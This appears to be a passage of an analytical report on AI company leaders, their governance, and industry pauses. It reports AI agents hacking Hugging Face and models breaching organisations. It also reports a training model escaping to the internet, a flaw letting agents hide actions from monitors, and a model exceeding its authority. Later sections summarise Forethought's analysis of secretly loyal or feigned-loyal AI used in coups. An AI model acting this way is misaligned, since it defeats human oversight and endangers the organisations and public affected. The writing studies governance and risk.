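Hassabis gave up control of DeepMind early. He founded the company in 2010 to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, and in 2014 he and his co-founders sold it to Google. According to *Genius Makers*, a 2021 book by the journalist Cade Metz, Facebook had offered the founders more money. Google gave DeepMind the computing power it needed and agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for weapons. The founders later spent years trying to win more independence from Google and failed.

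In February 2025 Hassabis co-signed a post announcing principles under which Google no longer ruled out work on weapons. He argued that democracies should lead the development of AI. He may have changed his mind, but selling DeepMind to Google had also left him with little power to enforce the original promise. That year he told The Guardian that, if he had had his way, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and perhaps used it to cure cancer. Selling DeepMind shows that he wasn't determined to stay in sole control, although he may have expected more independence than he got.

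Zuckerberg made the opposite choice. In 2006 he turned down Yahoo's offer of about $1 billion for Facebook. He told employees in 2019 that investors would have fired him at several points if he hadn't had voting control, and gave the Yahoo decision as an example. He holds only about an eighth of Meta's shares but a majority of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each.

Zuckerberg's charitable plans also show how a person can give up money while keeping control. In 2015 he and his wife pledged to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. The company then proposed a new class of non-voting shares, which would have let him donate his wealth and keep voting control. Shareholders sued, and he dropped the plan in September 2017. He explained that Facebook's value had grown so much that he could fund his giving and still keep voting control for twenty years or more.

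In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, and contrasted this with companies that would direct superintelligence centrally. He was proposing to spread the use of the technology widely while keeping sole control of the company that trains the models.

### Whether the labels fit

| Leader | Stated aim | Choice that cost money | Choice about control | Rival reading |
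|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Prevent an AGI dictatorship; settle Mars | Gave OpenAI $38 million and declined shares | Sought initial control of OpenAI and left when refused | He wants to be in charge of whatever he funds |
| Altman | AI that benefits all of humanity | Took no direct stake in OpenAI | Praised the board's power to fire him, then returned after it did | The job is worth more to him than shares |
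| Amodei | Great benefits from AI without catastrophe | Risked a Pentagon contract over limits on use | Let a trust choose most of the board | A reputation for caution attracts staff and customers |
| Hassabis | Solve intelligence, then use it for science | Reportedly passed over a higher offer | Sold DeepMind to Google | The sale bought him computing power and security |
| Zuckerberg | Personal superintelligence for everyone | Refused $1 billion for Facebook | Kept a majority of the votes | He likes running Meta, whatever it makes |

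"Mission-driven" and "profit-seeking" are poor labels for these five people. All of them profess a mission and have passed up money, so none resembles the owner of the car washes, who would sell for the right price. But they were already rich, or about to be, when they made most of these choices, so it is hard to say how much any of them would give up for a mission, and harder to say how much risk they would take for one.

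The leaders differ more clearly over control. Zuckerberg and Musk have fought to keep it. Hassabis sold control of his company, and Amodei has agreed to a check that nobody has yet used against him. Altman has few formal powers but survived an attempt to remove him. These differences don't match the strength of their stated missions, since Musk has spoken of saving humanity from AI for longer than most of them and has asked for the most control. Zuckerberg wanted control of Facebook long before he wrote about superintelligence.

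A leader who wants control may still be sincere about his mission, since he may want control in order to protect it. Keeping control of a company is also not a gamble for control in the sense used here. These choices are better evidence of whether a leader will let others stop him than of whether he would ever try to seize power. On the first question, shareholders can outvote Musk at Tesla but not at SpaceX, Google's managers can dismiss Hassabis, and nobody at Meta can dismiss Zuckerberg.

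## Whether belief in a mission has made AI companies slow down or race

All five of these leaders are already gambling. Their companies are racing to build AI systems that several of them think could cause a catastrophe. They accept the danger because they expect great benefits, or because they fear what will happen if somebody else gets there first. This is not a gamble for control, because governments can still stop them and nobody gains unchecked power just by joining the race. But the race does show how people who think their work will decide the future behave when ruin is possible, and whether they behave differently from competitors who want to sell a product.

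### How likely the leaders think a catastrophe is

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement by the non-profit Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Earlier that year Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was about a 20% chance of annihilation. Altman described the worst case in 2023 as "lights out for all of us" but didn't say how likely it was, and Hassabis has said only that the risk is not zero. Zuckerberg has sounded the least worried, and in 2017 he called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible".

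These are offhand guesses about loosely defined events, so the difference between 20% and 25% isn't meaningful. Fear also seems to have had little effect on who builds AI. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, and that same month he registered a new AI company. Zuckerberg, who feared the technology least, joined the same race. But looking only at the heads of AI companies leaves out anyone whose worry kept them from building AI.

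Amodei now argues that the danger of AI depends on how carefully people build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls it a mistake to imagine building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", and he thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. He is right that the risk isn't fixed, but anyone deciding whether to keep building still has to judge how much danger will remain after the precautions companies actually take. His 25% was presumably a guess of that kind.

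### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the founders started the company because they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and were not "confident it will go well". Anthropic has called its decision to build the technology anyway "a calculated bet" (quoted by kouteiheika in a Hacker News comment, December 2025). The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that not building the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers, though he thinks building it too fast is reckless.

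Altman had used similar reasoning about Google in 2015. When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause was not realistic. Several of these companies began because their founders distrusted somebody already in the race. OpenAI's founders feared Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI wanting more emphasis on safety, and Musk came to distrust both OpenAI and Google. Each new company was supposed to make the outcome safer but also added a competitor.

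An invented example shows when this reasoning works. Suppose a founder thinks AI will end in disaster 30% of the time if other companies build it first, but only 10% of the time if hers does. If she joins the race with a one-in-four chance of winning, she cuts the overall risk from 30% to 25%. But her entry also gives the others a reason to hurry. If the faster race makes disaster a fifth more likely whoever wins, the overall risk returns to 30%, the same as if she had stayed out. If her example instead makes the others careful enough to lower their risk to 26%, the overall risk drops to 22%.

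She may also be wrong about the 10%, because every competitor can say the same about itself. If four companies each believe that their own AI carries a 10% risk and everyone else's carries 30%, at least three of them are mistaken. Kouteiheika mocked Anthropic for claiming to be the safe choice while working with the American military, and thought the real danger was that a few rich and powerful people would monopolise AI.

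Amodei's reply is a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top". He says it means showing that careful practices are possible, so that competitors copy them to attract staff and customers, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

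Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes that admission as a reason to doubt the strategy. He thinks Anthropic encourages its rivals both to copy its safety practices and to race towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices are woefully inadequate. Amodei weakens the case for trying to be first by conceding that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully.

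There is some public evidence that other AI companies copied Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 on what safeguards its models would need as they became more capable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within nine months. It is harder to tell how much Anthropic has made the others hurry, since they would have competed with each other anyway.

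### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

That 2023 policy also said Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be sure the model was safe. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy and dropped this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

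Anthropic wrote in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes both remarks.

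According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the company lowered none of its existing safeguards but turned some of its most demanding goals into recommendations for the whole industry, including a high standard of security against model theft. Anthropic also promised regular risk reports and a list of non-binding safety goals, and said it would match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same. GovAI's first reaction was still "rather negative".

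Some people doubt that AI companies' pledges to delay development ever committed a company to stop while its rivals continued. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant conceded that an earlier explanation of these policies had relied mainly on government action and allowed for exceptions. But the explanation also promised to delay development "if needed", which the participant thought would be an odd thing to write if it meant only when rivals delayed too.

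Because a long pause could lose it customers, a company would have had good reason to drop the pledge whether it cared only about profit or believed that its own presence at the frontier made the world safer. Similarly, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's fear of a rival's victory has the same effect whatever the reason for it. Conviction may even have made the decision easier, since Anthropic could describe staying in the race as a duty.

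### Pauses after things went wrong

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026. In July a large group of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In August OpenAI began a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

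In September an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws this exposed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside groups had found other weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The groups had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

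In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. But OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*, so customers did not wait long for a newer version.

In July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

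Mission-driven companies are not the only ones to have slowed down, so these pauses are not good evidence that conviction makes leaders careful. Meta also delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay in September while implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. A leader can hold back a model because it isn't ready without thinking that the race is dangerous.

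Anthropic and OpenAI have announced more pauses than Google or xAI, and their leaders often talk about catastrophe. The two companies also had the most publicised accidents and some of the most capable models. With so few companies to compare, it isn't possible to tell how much their beliefs led to the extra pauses and how much they simply had more to fix.

### The call to slow the whole industry

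On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that everyone slow down AI development. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and he thought this could outrun people's ability to control it. He also thought that a group of agents that behaved as badly as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but was more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

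Amodei's plan begins with giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei was not asking anyone to halt, but he thought an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous would greatly reduce the risk. He said he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

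Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

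Altman made his promise about evaluators soon after his main rival did, which is a good example of the copying that Amodei hopes for. But the companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site.

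In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. A profit-seeking company would have little reason to open its records to outsiders who might embarrass it, unless it expected this to help its reputation.

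Anthropic also hid much of METR's evidence from the public. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He gave both a commercial reason and a safety reason, and an outsider can't tell whether either would have been enough alone.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He also said that no incident had forced the decision and that he would extend the delay if necessary. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial"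 in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had stopped improving the models' abilities and moved to safety and security, and more than a hundred others were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones.

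A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence and raising the limits as safety methods improve. They wrote that the September pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that the company was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. They added that OpenAI would choose to go without superintelligence if having it meant that people lost control of the future.

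The two companies disagree about who should enforce a limit. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that OpenAI wants the companies to agree on thresholds, using a measure of how well a model predicts text. The article doesn't say who would check them or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Amodei wants a law that lets public agencies or licensed reviewers block a model. The law would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build its successor. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, so he is apparently willing to be much more careful if his competitors must be too.

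The delay also looks smaller beside METR's finding. If Anthropic did nothing for six weeks of a year and worked at twice last year's speed for the other 46, it would still make about 77% more progress than last year.

### Other reasons to slow down

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company asking for a slowdown was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If everyone slows down together, the leader keeps its lead and may spend less on training. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes his plan easier for rivals to accept, but it also makes his support weaker evidence that he is willing to make sacrifices.

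*Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests another commercial reason, that spending billions on ever bigger models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling its shares on 19 November, the largest such sale in history according to UA.News, so it had plenty of money to see through the delay Amodei announced eleven days later. Some readers had called the September essay a marketing ploy ahead of the sale. The timing fits that reading, but a sincere leader might also want to set a precedent early, out of worry that shareholders would make it harder to slow down later.

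Regulators and employees gave the companies further reasons. A senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and in September an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the major AI companies. An Anthropic researcher had resigned days before Amodei's first essay, warning that AI could kill everyone, and employees of AI companies had signed open letters.

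| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it, by the company's account | Why a profit-seeker might do the same |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training in August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Lawsuits, investigations and angry customers |
| OpenAI pauses training in September | A model got access to the internet | Another escape would be harder to excuse |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model overstepped its authority in tests | Businesses won't pay for an agent that does this |
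| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Its models had breached three organisations | The same legal and commercial risks |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | A faulty launch would damage the product |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | No incident; more time for security and alignment | Theft of the model would be costly, and the company could afford to wait |

The last decision is the hardest to explain by profit alone, since nobody was forcing Anthropic to act and Google was still releasing models. But even a company that cared only about profit might spend six weeks improving its security if it expected its next model to be worth a fortune. The delay is therefore only modest evidence that Anthropic values safety for its own sake.

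### What would separate mission from profit

A profit-seeking company and a mission-driven one should both stop after an accident and support a slowdown that preserves their lead. Their behaviour should differ when stopping costs money that they can't expect to recover. The clearest case of a mission slowing a company down would be a company that was behind its rivals, had suffered no accident, and held back a finished model that customers wanted, especially if it kept holding back after a competitor released something similar.

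Time reported in 2024 that Anthropic had finished an early version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly because it feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became famous, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic probably lost a great deal by waiting, and no public accident had prompted the decision. But nobody then knew how popular chatbots would be, so the founders may have thought they were giving up much less. They also stopped holding back once a rival had gone first, as one would expect from their later reasoning about unilateral pauses.

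No company has clearly made a sacrifice of this kind in 2026. Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the mission, and he has said it would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The old pledge would have been a better test than this promise because it set a condition in advance for when the company had to stop, whereas outsiders can't easily tell when a company has changed its mind about whether AI can be safe.

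Racing is just as ambiguous, because a believer may race harder than someone who wants money. The profit-seeking firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can prefer to slow down, and so can a leader like the partner. The soloist, who regards sharing as nearly as bad as defeat, would keep going even if her rivals had verifiably stopped, because she wouldn't trust anyone else with the result. Finding out whether any AI company has such a leader would require seeing what its head did after the others stopped.

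The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary, and neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to limit the pace of AI. For now, a leader risks nothing by saying he would slow down if everyone did. If Congress took up a speed limit like Amodei's, the companies would have to choose whether to lobby for exceptions, and later whether to let inspectors stop a training run they had already paid for.

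## What a convinced leader still needs from followers and boards

A chief executive who wanted to defy such an inspector would need engineers willing to continue the training run and directors who did not dismiss him for it. A gamble for control needs far more help. A leader's chance of success depends largely on the people around her, though her beliefs may determine what chance she would accept.

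Suppose a plan to seize power would fail if any one of ten people refused to take part. If each is 90% likely to take part and they decide independently, the chance that all ten do is 35%. If a shared cause makes each person 99% likely to take part, that chance rises to 90%. The soloist, who wanted an 80% chance of success when her rival looked weak, would hold back at 35% but could go ahead at 90%.

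### How struggle makes followers loyal

*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) covers all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 and finds that those founded in violent social revolution were especially durable. Levitsky and his co-author Lucan Way count only twenty such regimes, because their definition is stricter than Colgan's. They require a mass movement from outside the state to overthrow the old regime by violence and then try to remake society. About 71% of these regimes lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19% of other authoritarian regimes.

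Levitsky and Way trace this durability to the danger that revolutionaries bring on themselves. Soon after taking power, when their armies are still weak, they seize property, attack religious institutions or try to spread the revolution abroad. A ruler who wanted only to stay in office would look for allies instead, so Levitsky and Way think ideology explains much of the risk-taking. These measures usually provoke a civil war or an invasion. Some regimes fall, as the Hungarian Soviet Republic did within months in 1919. Those that survive tend to have leaders who unite against the threat, an army and police that the revolutionaries built themselves, and no strong rivals left at home.

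Stalin benefited from this in June 1941. He had ignored warnings of the German invasion, and a few days after it began he withdrew to his country house. His senior colleagues left him in charge, although according to one account he seemed to expect them to arrest him when a group of them came to see him.

Belief was probably not enough to produce such loyalty. The revolutionaries of Algeria and Bolivia softened their programmes and avoided the worst of the fighting, and their regimes were less stable. Fear of foreign enemies and of Stalin also kept people obedient. Employees of an AI company who believe a reckless rival is about to win might similarly unite and treat criticism of their leader as help for the rival, though nobody has measured whether they do.

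### When believers turn on their leader

People who serve a cause can also decide that their leader has betrayed it. In 1657 the English Parliament offered the crown to Oliver Cromwell, who already ruled the country as Lord Protector. Many of his officers had fought a civil war against a king, and several of the most senior threatened to resign if he became one. Cromwell refused the crown. He said that Providence had ruled against the title, but historians usually give the army's opposition as a main reason. He still ruled with most of a king's powers.

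The sailors of Kronstadt, a naval base near Petrograd, had been among the Bolsheviks' fiercest supporters in 1917. In March 1921 they demanded free elections to the soviets, the workers' and soldiers' councils in whose name the party had taken power. Lenin's government sent the Red Army across the ice to crush them. Some soldiers refused to attack, and the first assault failed. About 300 delegates then left a party congress to join the fight, and the base fell within two weeks.

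Both groups acted from conviction, but Cromwell's officers commanded the soldiers his rule depended on, while the sailors held only one fortress and most of the party stood by Lenin. Whether believers can restrain a leader therefore depends on how much he needs those who object.

### Altman's dismissal and return

In 2023 the board of a non-profit controlled OpenAI's commercial arm. Its duty was to the mission, not to investors. Microsoft, which had reportedly committed $13 billion, had no seat on it. The six directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A majority could dismiss the chief executive.

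On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors fired Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and gave the staff almost no further explanation. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Over the weekend executives and investors pressed the directors to take Altman back. On Sunday night they instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new research group, and said it would hire their colleagues too.

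On Monday employees began signing a letter in which they threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. More than 700 of about 770 signed, including Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. The signatories claimed the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

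The directors' reasons for dismissing Altman are still in dispute. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes and had not told it in advance about the release of ChatGPT. Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not worries about safety, and found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman said he should have handled a dispute with one director more carefully.

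The letter doesn't show why the staff backed him. Many may have been loyal to Altman or thought the mission would die with the company. They also had money at stake, because they would soon be able to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Some may have signed because their colleagues had.

The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, and they used it. But they had no successor whom the staff would follow, and they would have had little left to control if the staff had quit. If 700 people could force a board to take Altman back, they could presumably also force him out if they came to distrust him as Cromwell's officers distrusted a king.

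### Who can dismiss the chief executive now

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the commercial company's directors, who can dismiss Altman. When the change took effect, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the second board added little independent supervision. Altman has been a director again since March 2024.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, while the founders effectively control the other three seats, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The trust cannot dismiss Amodei itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It would have to elect directors willing to do so.

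The trust has less control over its fourth board seat than over the other three. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten version of an Associated Press report, the trust nominates this director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove them, and the founders will probably control that committee. Stock exchange rules normally require the committee to be independent. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from the rule, and that the company is using the exemption to put its president Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, on the committee. If the founders and the trust disagreed about the chief executive, each side could probably count on three directors, and the seventh, whom neither side could have chosen alone, would decide.

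Dario Amodei is still easier to remove than Zuckerberg. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the special voting rights of Anthropic's founders with those of Zuckerberg and Musk, but Anthropic's seven founders share theirs. Together they hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it (*Anthropic IPO*, Financial Express). Amodei therefore needs the support of at least three of the other six to decide how the share is voted.

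The founders could also try to abolish the trust. This takes the consent of all seven of them and a majority of the voting shareholders, so any one founder could block it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". Anthropic's employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, so a long delay could cost them a great deal, much as OpenAI's collapse would have cost its staff in 2023.

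Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis of UC Berkeley School of Law says Twitter's directors might have distrusted Musk, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation, he says, could have weighed other considerations. Experts also told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society.

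This leeway makes it easier for directors to put safety before profit, but also for a convinced leader to tell investors that the mission requires whatever he has decided to do. Only shareholders can sue the directors for striking the wrong balance, and at Anthropic the founders can outvote the other shareholders on most matters, so measures that protect the mission from investors also protect the people who interpret it.

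| Company | Who can dismiss its leader | What makes this difficult |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Directors whom the OpenAI Foundation appoints | Staff and investors brought Altman back in 2023 |
| Anthropic | The board, where the trust elects most directors | The founders have a say over the deciding seat |
| Meta | The board in theory | Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes and could replace the directors |
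| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Little, since Hassabis is an employee; Alphabet's two founders hold most of its votes |
| xAI | The board of its owner, SpaceX, in theory | Musk has a majority of the votes |

### Staff who resign or protest

Most employees who lose faith in a company leave one at a time. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, both left the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the demand and said it would not cancel anyone's shares.

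That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked AI companies to let staff take concerns about risks to regulators and the public. In 2025 a dozen former OpenAI employees supported Musk's attempt in court to stop the non-profit from giving up control of the company. They may have helped, but OpenAI abandoned that plan in May after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to block it.

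Smaller protests have usually changed little. About 200 people at Google DeepMind, perhaps one in twenty of its staff, signed a letter in May 2024 urging the company to end its military contracts. Google didn't end them, and within a year it had dropped its pledge not to work on weapons. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, but the agreement stood.

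Employees of AI companies have also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter whose title is close to that of Amodei's September essay. Signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. When a chief executive is himself publicly calling for a slower pace, a letter on the same theme can't show whether his staff could restrain him if he changed his mind.

Resignations may even weaken the check that staff provide. Suppose a quarter of a company's researchers would refuse to help their leader break the law, and that these researchers are also the most likely to resign over smaller matters. After a few years of such departures, nearly everyone left would be willing to help, although nobody had become more loyal. Anthropic's founders, for example, had left OpenAI before its board fired Sam Altman in 2023, so they could not take either side as employees.

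### If a leader no longer needed followers

OpenAI's staff had influence because the company could not train or run its models without them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what would happen if AI systems could do that work, as well as the work of soldiers and officials. People sometimes refuse orders they think are wrong, and soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be. An AI workforce that obeyed one person would remove this obstacle, so the leader in the invented plan would no longer have to worry that any of the ten people it needed might refuse.

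Forethought describes three ways this could happen. Heads of state or company leaders could openly have AI systems built to obey them above all. Someone inside a company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which those systems might pass on to later models, including ones used by governments and armies. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for strategy, hacking or weapons research that nobody else could match. All three require AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published its analysis.

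Its proposed safeguards aim to make sure that somebody can still say no:

- Developers would train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty.
- Outside auditors would examine models and their training data for hidden loyalties, and security rules would bind even the most senior executives.
- Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person would command enough of it to stage a coup.
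- Companies would share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies, keep strong boards, protect whistleblowers, and let employees keep their influence even once AI could replace them.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove these safeguards first, but offers several replies. A government cannot change its contracts with AI suppliers on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their say. Many people who would seize power might do so only if they had an easy opportunity. Leaders who don't yet know which of them will be able to seize power all have reason to want protection from the others.

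These replies work better against some leaders than others. An opportunist who never finds an easy opening may never try to take power. A soloist who hates sharing power has reason to start weakening the safeguards years in advance, and may sincerely tell her staff that she is doing it for the mission. She also has less reason to want protection from her rivals if she expects to be ahead of them. Safeguards that outsiders enforce therefore work better against a convinced leader than rules she has agreed to follow.

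The safeguards also have drawbacks. Sharing a dangerous capability with more people gives thieves and terrorists more chances to get it, so Forethought would let only trusted bodies have the most dangerous ones and would monitor their use. A system that refuses illegal orders has to decide what is illegal, which is hardest in a constitutional crisis, when a court and a president disagree. Overly cautious systems would slow useful work and give a leader a good excuse to drop the safeguards.

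A leader's AI workers might also turn out to be disloyal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not following OpenAI's orders. Forethought thinks someone could attempt a coup with AI systems that only pretended to be loyal, and that the coup might succeed until the systems took power for themselves.

### How far a company resembles a personalist regime

Zuckerberg and Musk resemble personalist rulers in one respect, since neither the board nor the shareholders can remove them from Meta or SpaceX against their will. The comparison is reasonable for decisions that the law leaves to companies, such as when to train a larger model, because a founder with a majority of the votes can overrule everyone else. Colgan and Weeks found that unchecked revolutionaries lead their countries into more conflict, which is a reason for unease, though not evidence about companies.

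The comparison between dictators and chief executives fails once a leader breaks the law. Unlike a chief executive, a dictator commands the police and appoints the judges who would have to restrain him, and no outside police force has authority over his state. FTX's directors did little to restrain Bankman-Fried, but the police arrested him about a month after the company collapsed. He was punished, but only after his customers' money was gone.

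Employees are also freer to leave than a dictator's subordinates. Stalin's colleagues could not resign and join a competitor, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do within three days of Sam Altman's firing. A chief executive who loses his job keeps his fortune and his liberty, so he has less reason than a dictator to take desperate measures to stay in charge.

All of this depends on the state remaining stronger than the company and able to see what it is doing. Forethought worries that one company might get so far ahead that its auditors, with weaker tools, could not detect a secret loyalty. METR learned about Anthropic's pace of development partly by interviewing its staff. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer people inside the company would know the answers.
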